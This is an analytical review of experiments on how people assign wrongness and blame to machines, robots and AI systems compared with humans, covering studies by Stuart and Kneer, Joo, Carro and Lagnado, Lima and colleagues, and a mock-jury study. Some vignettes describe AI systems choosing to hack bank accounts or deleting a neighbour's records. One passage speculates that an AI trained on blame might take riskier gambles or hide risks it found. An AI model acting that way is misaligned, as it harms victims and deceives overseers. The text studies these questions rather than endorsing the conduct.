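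The reversal is fragile. When the analysis adjusts for how harshly each participant judges in general, the coefficients for machines become almost identical (0.256 for harm and 0.255 for intention), so the predicted judgments of the accident and the failed attempt are nearly the same. The prediction for the failed attempt is also an extrapolation, since none of the nine scenarios describes one. The same adjustment raised the intention coefficient for machines from 0.216 to 0.255 but barely changed the one for humans. This would be expected if people differed in how they interpreted a machine's intention and those differences had hidden some of its effect.

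People judged the machine more like a human when it was described as having more agency, but describing it as having more experience had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues' simplified equations give the accident from the table a wrongness of 0.52 for a low-agency machine, 0.42 for a high-agency one, and 0.38 for a human. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between the human and machine equations shrank from 0.068 to 0.030.

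Zhang and colleagues conclude that agency makes people give less weight to harm and more to intention. The evidence for less weight on harm is fairly good, because harm counts for less when the machine has high agency and the act seems unintentional, both with and without the adjustment for severity.

The evidence that agency increases the weight of intention is weaker. The simplified equations keep only the terms that were significant in both versions, which leaves out one that works against this conclusion. When that term is included, agency increases the weight of intention only if perceived harm is above about 0.39 in one version and 0.79 in the other. The median harm rating was 0.4, so in a typical scenario agency left the weight of intention about the same or reduced it.

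This matters for applying the book to current systems, because its machines are excavators, cars and unnamed algorithms, and it explicitly covers only AI limited to narrow tasks. An AI agent that writes out a plan and explains its choices may seem to have much more agency. If so, people might excuse its accidents more readily than the book suggests. However, Zhang and colleagues changed only a few words of description, and a machine called Alice may have seemed fairly human to begin with. They mostly reproduced the book's results, but with smaller effects.

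### Newer experiments

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give the slogan mixed support at best. None of the experiments below repeats the book's scenarios with a chatbot or an AI agent as the actor, so they test the general idea rather than replicate the original results.

The closest test, *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (Merz and Terrucha, 2026), varies both intention and outcome. It reports preliminary results from a game in which a human or an AI makes a well-meant or selfish choice and chance can turn it into a fair or unfair result. Participants then decide on a punishment. Punishment depended mostly on outcomes, and intentions had only a marginal effect even for human decision-makers. When the outcome was unintentional, people didn't punish the AI significantly more or less than the human. This contradicts the slogan on both counts, but the study measured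 punishment, which depends more on outcomes than judgments of wrongness do, and the book's equations are about wrongness.

The same caution applies to *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025). Participants rewarded or penalized someone who had made a risky investment for them, either by choosing it personally or by leaving the choice to an algorithm. In both cases, the investment's result strongly influenced the reward or penalty, so people do judge humans by outcomes when money is at stake.

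In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed both humans and machines more for breaking a norm than for following one, and that the difference was about the same for both. If people cared only about a machine's results, breaking a norm should have increased blame less for machines than for humans. The machines in these studies seemed to act autonomously, which may be why people held them to human standards. That explanation would fit the effect of agency on judgments of Alice.

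Studies of cars differ on whether people blame automated drivers more or less than human ones. As *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes, one experiment found that people blamed the automated driver less when it shared control with a human and both made a mistake. Another found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. The falling-tree scenario differs from the shared-control case because nobody makes a mistake in it. People may forgive a human more easily for bad luck than for an error, and what the driver could have known helps distinguish bad luck from error. The book's scenarios seldom vary what the driver could have known, but other experiments specify what the machine knows.

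## Experiments that vary what the machine knew

The simplest way to find out whether people care what a machine knew is to tell them what it knew. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, did this with a story about a potato farm. Jarvis manages the fields for a company called Shill & Co. and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. The story varied in three ways:

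- Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company (Jarvis Ltd.), or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions.
- After describing the pollution, the story continues "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this".
- In a dry season the fertilizer stays concentrated and many people nearby fall seriously ill. In a rainy season the water dilutes it and nobody suffers at all.

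This gives 12 versions, and each participant read one. Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 Americans through Mechanical Turk and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated how much they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and that he wanted to. Stuart and Kneer's preprint also lists a question about whether he polluted it intentionally but reports no results for it, and the published paper leaves the question out.

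The experiment resembles Cushman's four-cell design but varies knowledge instead of intention. When Jarvis knows about the pollution, he accepts it for the sake of a bigger harvest, but participants' average agreement that he wanted to pollute was still below the midpoint of the scale. The case where he knows and it rains is therefore a risk that turned out well rather than a failed attempt to harm.

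### Knowledge mattered most, for the robot too

The results use partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in ratings goes with one factor:

ηp² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS_effect is the variation that comes from the factor, and SS_error is the variation among people who read the same version. The measure leaves out the variation due to the other factors, so the values in a column don't add up to a meaningful total. The symbol × marks an interaction between factors.

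| Factor | Wrongness: ηp² | Wrongness: p | Blame: ηp² | Blame: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | .189 | < .001 | .219 | < .001 |
| Outcome | .018 | .002 | .002 | .295 |
| Agent | .001 | .758 | .038 | < .001 |
| Agent × knowledge | .002 | .575 | .011 | .058 |
| Agent × outcome | .025 | .002 | .040 | < .001 |
| Knowledge × outcome | .002 | .342 | .006 | .073 |
| All three together | .011 | .070 | .003 | .430 |

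Knowledge had by far the largest effect. Partial eta squared exaggerates the difference, as Cushman's percentages did, but in rating points knowledge still changed wrongness ratings about three and a half times as much as the outcome did. Participants on average rated the act on the "wrong" half of the scale when Jarvis knew and on the other half when he didn't, regardless of who Jarvis was or how the season turned out.

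What the agent knew also affected judgments of wrongness about as much for the robot as for the human and the company. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people judge machines by outcomes.

The paper's text calls the three-way interaction for wrongness significant, but its p-value is .070, above the usual threshold of .05. The F-value in the appendix gives the same p-value, so the mistake is in the wording. The mistake matters little because the effect is very small.

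The tiny outcome effect on blame (.002) is more misleading because it averages over the three agents. Harm moved blame in different directions for different agents, so the effects largely cancelled out, as the agent × outcome row shows.

Later papers summarise the blame results differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes blame as relatively similar across the three agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that people blame a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. Both summaries are fair, because people blamed the robot only slightly less.

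### Did participants really think the robot knew?

People say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city without believing that phones can think. To test whether participants were speaking this loosely, Stuart and Kneer showed them the story again with four statements on one screen: Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information, and was aware that the groundwater would be polluted. Someone who thought the robot only stored the relevant data could now agree that it had information but deny that it knew.

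Participants' preferences among the four statements didn't differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company (p = .390). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they attribute knowledge to robots, and that this explains why they also blame robots.

The test may not have been sensitive enough to support that conclusion. Among people who read about the robot, ratings of the four statements correlated between 0.88 and 0.97, so most participants treated the statements as near-synonyms. They had also just answered a question about whether Jarvis knew, and may have wanted to be consistent with that answer. The story also includes the words "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing may only show that they had read it carefully.

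### The inverse outcome effect

Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. People usually blame a human more after a bad outcome. These participants blamed both the employee and the company more after a bad outcome when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution, but when he did know, the outcome made no significant difference to how much they blamed either one.

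The interaction between agent and outcome is clear (p < .001), but it shows only that harm affects blame differently for different agents. It would also appear if harm raised blame for humans and companies and left blame for the robot unchanged. The evidence that harm lowers the robot's blame comes from two comparisons, one where the robot knew (p = .047) and one where it didn't (p = .078). The difference in each is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, with about 45 people per version. Both differences point the same way, and because the comparisons involve different people, they can be pooled by Stouffer's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, which gives a p-value of about .008. That would be decent evidence for a predicted effect, but Stuart and Kneer hadn't predicted this one and describe it as astonishing.

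The outcome may also have affected how much participants thought the robot knew. When the story said that Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants thought the robot had known less than the human had (p = .027). When it rained instead, the difference wasn't significant (p = .910). Perhaps harm makes people doubt that the robot knew, and they then blame it less. But overall, the outcome's effect on perceived knowledge didn't differ significantly across agents (p = .102), and Stuart and Kneer leave the idea as a hypothesis.

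### Three explanations

The preprint offers three explanations, all of which involve people turning from the robot to a human once somebody gets hurt.

**People look for a responsible human.** When someone is harmed, people want somebody to answer for it, and a robot can't pay damages or go to prison. They therefore play down what the robot knew and how much blame it deserves so that they can keep looking for a human culprit. When nobody gets hurt, they don't need a culprit and judge the robot much as they would a person. If so, harm should lower both the knowledge and the blame people attribute to the robot, and raise blame for the people behind it. The effect should also shrink if the story names a human who has already accepted responsibility.

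**People may use blame to teach.** They blame a robot that got lucky because they want it to take more care next time. After harm, they instead blame the human whose behaviour they see as the real cause. If so, the effect should depend on whether the robot can learn from criticism, and a robot with fixed programming should get little blame even when it gets lucky. The explanation is weak in one respect, because it has to assume that people stop seeing the robot as the cause after harm. Otherwise, a robot that has just made people ill would need the lesson at least as much as one that got lucky.

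One possible explanation is that people use blame to deter others. Punishing a person can do this, but punishing a robot won't deter other robots, so people look for a human to punish after harm. Stuart and Kneer point out that this explains why the robot gets little blame after harm, but not why it gets more blame when there is no harm. If the explanation is right, people would also blame the robot more if other machines could learn from its punishment.

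The published paper keeps only the first of the three explanations. Only that one directly predicts lower perceived knowledge after harm, but the evidence for this prediction is the weakest part of the results.

Another possible explanation is that causing harm makes a robot seem to have less of a mind. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), which Stuart and Kneer discuss, found that people attributed less of a mind to malevolent robots than to benevolent ones. If people blame only things with minds, this would lower the robot's blame. But the paper found the same reduction for cruel humans, so seeming to have less of a mind doesn't explain why harm raised blame for the employee. The paper also studied malicious robots, and Jarvis isn't malicious.

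### Training a machine on blame

Stuart and Kneer worry about what would happen if an AI system learned from this kind of blame. Suppose that people give a robot that knowingly takes a risk a blame rating of 5 when nothing happens and 4 when somebody gets hurt. (These numbers are invented.) If the chance of harm is p, the average blame is

5(1 − p) + 4p = 5 − p

A gamble with a 10% chance of harm gets an average blame rating of 4.9, and one with a 50% chance gets 4.5. A system that learned only to reduce blame would choose the more dangerous gamble.

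This assumes that the training uses blame alone, ignoring the harm itself, and that the system can choose only between risky options. If it could also use a harmless fertilizer and get a rating of 1, blame would still steer it towards safety. It also assumes that the inverse effect persists when people see real consequences instead of reading about invented ones.

The much larger effect of knowledge suggests that training on blame could also discourage a system from checking for risks, or encourage it to hide what it has found, a problem Stuart and Kneer don't discuss. If people give the robot a blame rating of only 3 for the same act when it doesn't know the risk, not knowing lowers its blame by about 2 points, far more than choosing the riskier gamble does.

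The published paper also describes a possible benefit. If people blame an AI system less after serious harm, its owners and designers may find it harder to shift blame onto the system.

### Has the effect reappeared?

Kneer and Stuart also ran the closest follow-up, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. They gave 347 Americans a new version of the farm story in which Jarvis is always a robot. It is aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway. The pollution either makes many people ill or has no effect on anyone's health.

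The robot comes in three levels of sophistication. The simplest has concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. The middle one also understands pollution and human health, can talk with people, and forms and tests guesses about what they are thinking. The most advanced also has something like emotions, acquired by linking "distress" to states such as a low battery.

The inverse outcome effect didn't reappear. Whether people fell ill had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the robot (p = .418). With about 170 participants per outcome, that p-value implies a difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations, though the paper doesn't report its direction. Allowing for sampling error, the difference could be as large as about 0.3, so an inverse effect as large as the original 0.4 is unlikely in this version of the story.

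It could still exist in the original version. The new story states the size of the risk, and stating a probability shrank ordinary outcome effects in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood experiments. The average also includes the simplest robot, which participants thought didn't understand the risk. The experiment also had no human Jarvis, so it couldn't test whether harm affects blame differently for robots and humans, which was the better-supported part of the original finding.

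The robot's sophistication had a large effect on whether people thought it knew about the danger (ηp² = .347) and a smaller one on blame (.131). Both rose between the simplest robot and the middle one, but adding quasi-emotions made no detectable further difference. The story described all three robots as aware of the risk of pollution, but participants doubted that a robot with no concept of human health knew it was endangering anyone's health. They still considered the act about equally wrong for all three robots.

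### Grace as a robot

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How Much Do You Blame a Robot That Harms Someone?*, Isguzar (2020) put a robot into the poisoned coffee story. The character Grace was a human, the lifelike robot Sophia, or Nao, a small robot that looks much less human. In the first experiment, 102 people rated from 0 to 10 how much Grace was to blame for an accident and then for a failed attempt to poison her friend.

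Participants blamed Grace more for the failed attempt than for the accident, although the failed attempt hurt nobody (p < .001), and the gap didn't differ significantly between the human and the robots (p = .262). Zhang and colleagues lacked this direct comparison, but their equations predicted that people would judge a machine's accident more harshly than its failed attempt. Isguzar's results point the other way, and they are stronger evidence because participants rated blame, which usually depends more on outcomes than judgments of wrongness do.

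Only 34 people judged each version of Grace, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between agents. The participants came from Isguzar's network and always read the accident first. In the accident, the poison was in a pot labelled "sugar", and many participants blamed whoever had put it there. A more careless Grace might have drawn more blame.

A second experiment, with 180 people recruited online, compared the accident with a successful poisoning. Intention again raised blame, with no significant difference between agents (p = .638). Blame for the deliberate poisoning rose slightly from Nao to Sophia to the human, but this trend explained only about 3% of the variation.

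In written comments, some participants held the robot to a different standard of care. They thought a robot should have been able to scan the powder and recognise the poison, which nobody expects of a person making coffee. One participant gave Nao the maximum blame for the accident and none for the deliberate poisoning, because "She did what was expected of her." This participant saw the accident as a malfunction and the murder as the machine working as its programmers intended. The view may be unusual, but it shows that "intentional" can mean something different when the agent is a robot.

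### Language models and AI agents

No published replication seems to replace Jarvis with a language model or an AI agent. Carro and Lagnado's experiments are the closest in subject, and they also vary how much the AI decides for itself. In one set of stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts, either because a user told it to or because the user asked it to make money and it chose hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100. In a second set, an AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking.

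| Who does the hacking | Told to hack | Told only to make money |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 47 | 74 |
| Human | 87 | 94 |

The act and the losses are the same in all four conditions, so someone who judged only by outcomes would rate them all the same. People blamed the AI far more when it chose the harmful method itself. They also thought it had been better able to foresee the losses (69 against 52). In a further experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the language model rose from 48 to 70 when it had chosen the method.

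The human's rating changed much less, but it started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Letting the AI choose the method also changes several things at once, including its freedom, apparent knowledge and apparent intention. Because the accounts always lose money, these experiments can't show whether the inverse outcome effect extends to current AI systems.

### Stated knowledge and inferred intention

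Knowledge matters a great deal in judgments of Jarvis the robot, even though intention has very little weight in the regressions for machines in *How Humans Judge Machines*.

One reason is that the farm story states what the robot knew, whereas the book's participants had to infer whether a car or an algorithm acted intentionally. These inferences depend on the wording of the story. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* suggests that people default to charitable explanations when nothing in the story indicates a guilty mind.

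Noisy ratings of intention would also make the book's regressions underestimate its weight. With a single predictor, the size of the error is easy to calculate:

estimated weight = true weight × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of what people actually think about the agent's intention, and N is the variance of the noise in their answers. In an invented example, the true weight is 0.5 for both humans and machines, and N is 0.04 for both. If views of human intention vary widely (V = 0.16), the estimate for humans is 0.40. If views of machine intention cluster in the middle of the scale (V = 0.04), the estimate for machines is 0.25. The gap between the two estimates comes entirely from noise. Assigning knowledge at random, as Stuart and Kneer did, avoids this problem.

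The two kinds of study also examine different mental states. A robot can know that its fertilizer pollutes without intending the pollution, and people may find it easier to believe that a machine has knowledge than that it has intentions. Disapproval may also have raised both the harm and intention ratings in the book, which would make the regression overstate the weight of harm. Stuart and Kneer varied the actual outcome instead, but a participant could still think it harmful to use a polluting fertilizer in a rainy year.

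Stuart and Kneer used a single story, while the book used many. Adding participants makes the result for Jarvis more precise but can't show whether it applies to driverless cars or hiring algorithms. The farm story might be unusual in making the robot's knowledge so prominent, or in having a risk that depends on the weather.

None of this explains the inverse outcome effect, which conflicts more directly with the book. If people judge machines mainly by harm, a robot should get more blame when its fertilizer makes people ill than when it happens to harm no one, not less. However, the book measured judgments of wrongness, and people may think a machine's action was very wrong without thinking the machine deserves blame.

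A better test would specify what the machine knew in many of the book's scenarios. The driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree could either know or not know that a pedestrian was in its path, and could either injure the pedestrian or narrowly miss. Matching versions would have a human driver. Researchers could also show what the machine intends instead of stating it. *Well, at least it tried* does this with video clips in which a robot appears to have a good or bad intention and its action then turns out well or badly. This is closer to how people encounter real machines, since they are rarely told what those machines know.

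## Dividing blame between an AI system and the people around it

Reports of real incidents rarely include what an AI system knew or intended. Without this information, people who hear that a system has caused harm may assume it has a mind and blame it. They may also look for a human who built the system, ran it or told it what to do. Some do both. In a mock-jury experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), one participant gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting a shop's files, but added that it could do this only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

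### Cause, blame and payment

Whether an AI system caused a harm is a separate question from whether it deserves blame and who should pay. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes the philosopher John Danaher's argument that a robot can cause an injury without being a suitable target of blame, because it has no beliefs or intentions and isn't sensitive to moral reasons.

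The party that has to pay for a harm may not be the one people blame. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if nobody proves that it was careless. People can blame an AI system, but it can't pay anything, and American law doesn't allow it to be a defendant. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* uses the term "liability gap" for cases where legal liability doesn't match moral responsibility. For example, a drone might injure a passer-by, and the law might hold none of the people who chose to fly it liable.

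### Does a mind-like AI take blame away from its makers?

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined whether seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more and the humans involved less. In the first study, 180 people each read three stories drawn from real incidents. In one, an AI in a photo app labels a user's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI gives people of high social status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated the AI's agency (awareness, planning and intentional decisions) and its experience (emotions and personality). They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

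On average, participants gave the AI 8% of the blame, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Participants who rated the AI's mind one point higher on a seven-point scale gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the blame, on average, and the company 3.0 points less. Perceived mind was not reliably linked to the programmer's or the government's share. Perceived experience predicted the AI's share better than perceived agency did, whereas agency mattered more when Zhang and colleagues varied the description of Alice. Study 1 can't show which judgment came first, because someone who already wants to blame an AI may credit it with a mind to justify doing so.

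Joo then varied the description of the AI. In Study 2, 163 people read about either an unnamed AI program or one with a name and a personality, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who enjoys hiking and has a dog. They rated each party's fault separately. In Study 3, 101 people read about an AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties. Some of them read that the AI was called Tony, liked to play the guitar and could make intentional decisions.

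| Party | Study 2, rating from 1 to 7: plain AI | Study 2: mind-like AI | Study 3, share of 100%: plain AI | Study 3: mind-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| Team managing the AI | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The mind-like AI received more blame in both studies, and the programmer never received significantly less. The company's share fell only when the blame had to total 100%. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company's rating rose slightly, but not significantly.

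Asking people to divide a fixed total of blame can create the appearance of scapegoating. Suppose someone thinks the company deserves 6 points of blame and the AI deserves 1, so the company's share is 6/7, or 86%. If a description of the AI's hobbies raises the AI's blame to 3 points, the company's share drops to 6/9, or 67%, even though this person still thinks the company deserves 6 points.

This can't be the whole explanation for Study 3, because the company lost more blame than the AI gained. But the result is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. Two-sided tests would roughly double both, and Joo hadn't predicted which human party would benefit. A more mind-like AI probably attracts somewhat more blame. There is no good evidence that it reduces the blame on programmers, and only weak evidence that it reduces the blame on companies.

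### Who chose the crime

Joo's stories leave the AI's intention open, but Carro and Lagnado's stories about hacked bank accounts specify who decided on the harmful act. In their Study 1, 50 people read the version in which the user, Henry Brown, asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. They answered four questions about Brown and four about the AI, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Question | AI | User |
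|---|---|---|
| How far did it or he cause the losses? | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| How much blame? | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| How foreseeable were the losses to it or him? | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| How likely were the losses without it or him? | 16.1 | 38.3 |

The AI was judged more responsible than Henry on all four questions. (In the last row, a lower number means that the agent mattered more.) But unlike Henry, the AI chose the crime, carried it out and took the last step before the losses. Later studies varied these roles. Some of their stories describe misuse, in which a user wants the AI to do something harmful. Others describe misalignment, in which the user's request is innocent and the AI chooses a harmful way to fulfil it.

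| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack, AI hacks | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| Human mentions his political plans, AI decides to seek money and hacks | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells human to hack, human hacks | 57 | 87 |
| AI tells human to make money, human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

When only the human or only the AI chose to commit the crime, participants gave that one most of the blame. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more, whichever role the human had, so closeness to the harm can't explain the results. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little freedom to refuse, while a human following an AI's orders could have refused.

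The most surprising result is in the third row, where Henry asks for nothing and only tells the AI that he wants to fund a political campaign. He still gets a blame rating of 49, about the same as when he asks for money. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as its method didn't raise its blame either. With just over 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference, but participants were clearly reluctant to clear the human of all blame.

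Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the misuse version, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the user a blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the misalignment version, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and the user left it running while he went shopping. Participants blamed the developer most (82), followed by the AI (68) and the user (36).

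The two versions compare a developer who knew of the danger with one who should have found out, which resembles the difference between recklessness and negligence. Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62), but the difference in blame wasn't significant. This suggests that people may treat recklessness and negligence alike when a company releases an unsafe AI. However, the version with the reckless developer also involved a criminal user, whom participants may have blamed for some of the harm instead.

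Adding the developer barely changed how much participants blamed the AI, but in the misalignment story it lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human in the story affects only how people judge the other humans. But the user's blame fell further, to 28, in the experiment that split the AI into a language model and a tool, even though that story had no developer. (The tool received more blame than the language model, 79 against 70.) Perhaps adding suspects of any kind makes an innocent user look less important.

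These comparisons are also weaker than they look because the groups were recruited separately. The earlier story mentioned Henry's political campaign, which the later ones left out. Study 1 left it out too, and its participants gave him 45. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, a fall from 45 to 36 could easily be chance, but a fall to 28 probably isn't.

Meier and colleagues found a similar trade-off between humans and machines. More blame for one agent went with less for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

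### A bad reason or a bad outcome

Carro and Lagnado kept the outcome the same in every story. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, varied the outcome and the AI's stated reason separately. Their three studies had 1,153 participants. In Study 2, a woman named Taylor goes to hospital with nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and an AI system classes her as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, she either gets medication from a doctor or dies of a heart attack. The AI gives no reason for its decision, or gives as its reason either that she has no pre-existing conditions or that she is a woman. Study 3 added versions with kidney failure and racial discrimination.

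Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the hospital using it deserved. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the measure Stuart and Kneer used, with Study 2 before Study 3.

| What changed | AI | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient died | .02, .04 | .02, .03 | .07, .08 |
| The AI's stated reason | .02, .00 | .06, .07 | .02, .01 |

A death raised blame for all three, most of all for the hospital. The increase for the AI contrasts with the inverse outcome effect in the story of Jarvis the robot. The AI makes the same decision whether or not Taylor dies, so the difference in blame is a true outcome effect.

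The AI's discriminatory reason, that Taylor was a woman, mainly increased participants' blame for the developer. If a nurse had turned her away for that reason, we would expect people to blame the nurse. But in an analysis of all three studies, including one about a rejected job applicant, the effect on blame for the AI was close to zero. People seem to treat an AI's prejudice as evidence about whoever built it. Lima and colleagues suggest that people assign blame according to who has control, because developers decide how a system reasons while users decide where to rely on it.

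A non-discriminatory explanation did not change how much anyone was blamed. This weakens the hope that AI systems that explain their decisions will help people identify the humans responsible.

Participants' justifications for their ratings did predict how much they blamed the AI. Those who wrote that the machine made the decision, or was to blame, rated its blame about 1.8 points higher on the seven-point scale. Those who wrote that software can't be blamed rated it about 1.4 points lower, and those who pointed to its programming rated it about 1.0 lower. Adding these categories of justification to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 3% to 44%. Lima and colleagues conclude that blame for an AI depends mainly on whether people think machines can be blamed at all.

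The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is partly circular because participants wrote these comments to explain the ratings they had given. A better test would measure people's beliefs about blaming machines before they read the story. Lima and colleagues tried to change one related belief by telling some participants that the AI had learned its priorities without explicit rules from its developer. This had little effect on how autonomous the AI seemed and no detectable effect on blame.

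Participants who blamed the machine also blamed its developer about 0.3 points more than those who didn't. As in Joo's Study 2, people who rated each party separately could blame the AI without blaming the humans any less.

### Mock jurors who can't blame the AI

A court has to assign fault to someone, even if jurors would rather blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame when people can no longer assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They trained the participants to count an action as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

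Each participant judged two of four cases, all involving unintended harm worth $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet and a friend's advice to fast, and damages his kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
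- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. They then learned that the AI wasn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned some rules about who pays and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator on the screen showed what each party would owe.

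About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in about 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the lost data, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet, where Nguyen and colleagues designed the story so that the company didn't contribute to the harm. Blame was at most weakly linked to how much of a mind jurors saw in the AI systems they used themselves. This doesn't directly contradict Joo, who asked about the mind of the AI in the story.

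Three jurors who started from the same division of fault in the manuscript case show what can happen to the AI's share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who kept the others in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved fault towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

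Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user. They measure it against two standards. By the stricter one, the company should absorb everything, and 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI leaked (73%). But this counts the juror who kept the proportions the same, and that juror hasn't changed her view of anyone. The other standard allows for such rescaling. If the AI had a share of a% and another party had s%, that party's new share should be

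100·s / (100 − a)

For the victim in the table, this gives 100 × 10 / 85, or about 12%. By this standard, 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) leaked. Of these, 10 moved extra fault to the victim, 13 to the user and 3 to both.

The 27% figure is the better estimate of how often removing the AI hurt a victim or user, but it may still be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds only because they had to answer again. The verdicts that gave the AI no fault could help estimate how often that happened, since any change in them can't come from redistributing the AI's share.

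The final stage tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the victim paid. A comparison group learned that each defendant pays only for its own share of fault and that the victim's share comes off the total. The other jurors learned a rule with a sharp threshold. The last column shows how much more often than the comparison group they ended up on the side of the threshold that helps the victim.

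| Rule | What it does | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | A victim with 50% or more of the fault gets nothing | 4.7 |
| Joint and several liability | Any defendant at fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed | 0.6 |
| Joint and several liability with a 51% threshold | The same, but only for a defendant with most of the fault | 6.8 |

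None of the four changes was statistically significant individually, but their average of 3.9 points narrowly was (p = .036). Only 10 of 258 verdicts under these rules crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

Few jurors crossed a threshold. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, after assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript was safe, which the story didn't say. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and kept almost the same explanation. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold and gave a reason mentioned the money.

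### Choice, care and the ability to pay

In 14 verdicts under contributory negligence, jurors had given the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, and the calculator showed that the victim would get nothing as a result. Only one juror lowered the victim's share to zero. Many more should have done so if jurors mainly wanted the victim to get paid. The sample is small, but the result counts against the idea that people assign fault by looking for someone who can pay. A fuller test would tell jurors which parties had money, information that Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left out.

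People seem to consider the ability to pay, or something like it, when deciding who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

When nobody chose to cause harm, the jurors' verdicts mostly followed their views about each party's care. Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have, which are the two questions in Malle and colleagues' path model for unintentional harm. When a juror answered yes to more of these questions for one party than for another, the juror gave the first party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The answers predicted the size of the shares less well, since parties with identical answers received shares within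 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. The training had defined fault partly as a lack of care, so jurors may rely on care less without that instruction.

People may also blame whoever they want to do better next time. Lima and colleagues asked how responsible each party was for making sure that the AI's decision was correct. In their Study 3, the hospital scored 4.9 out of 6, the developer 4.3 and the AI 3.3. So people expect humans, more than the AI, to prevent mistakes, even when the AI makes the decision. But these ratings hardly depended on whether the patient died, while the blame ratings did, so blame must involve more than a view about whose job it is to prevent the harm. None of these experiments directly tests whether people blame those they want to improve, for example by comparing a system or company that can learn from criticism with one that can't.

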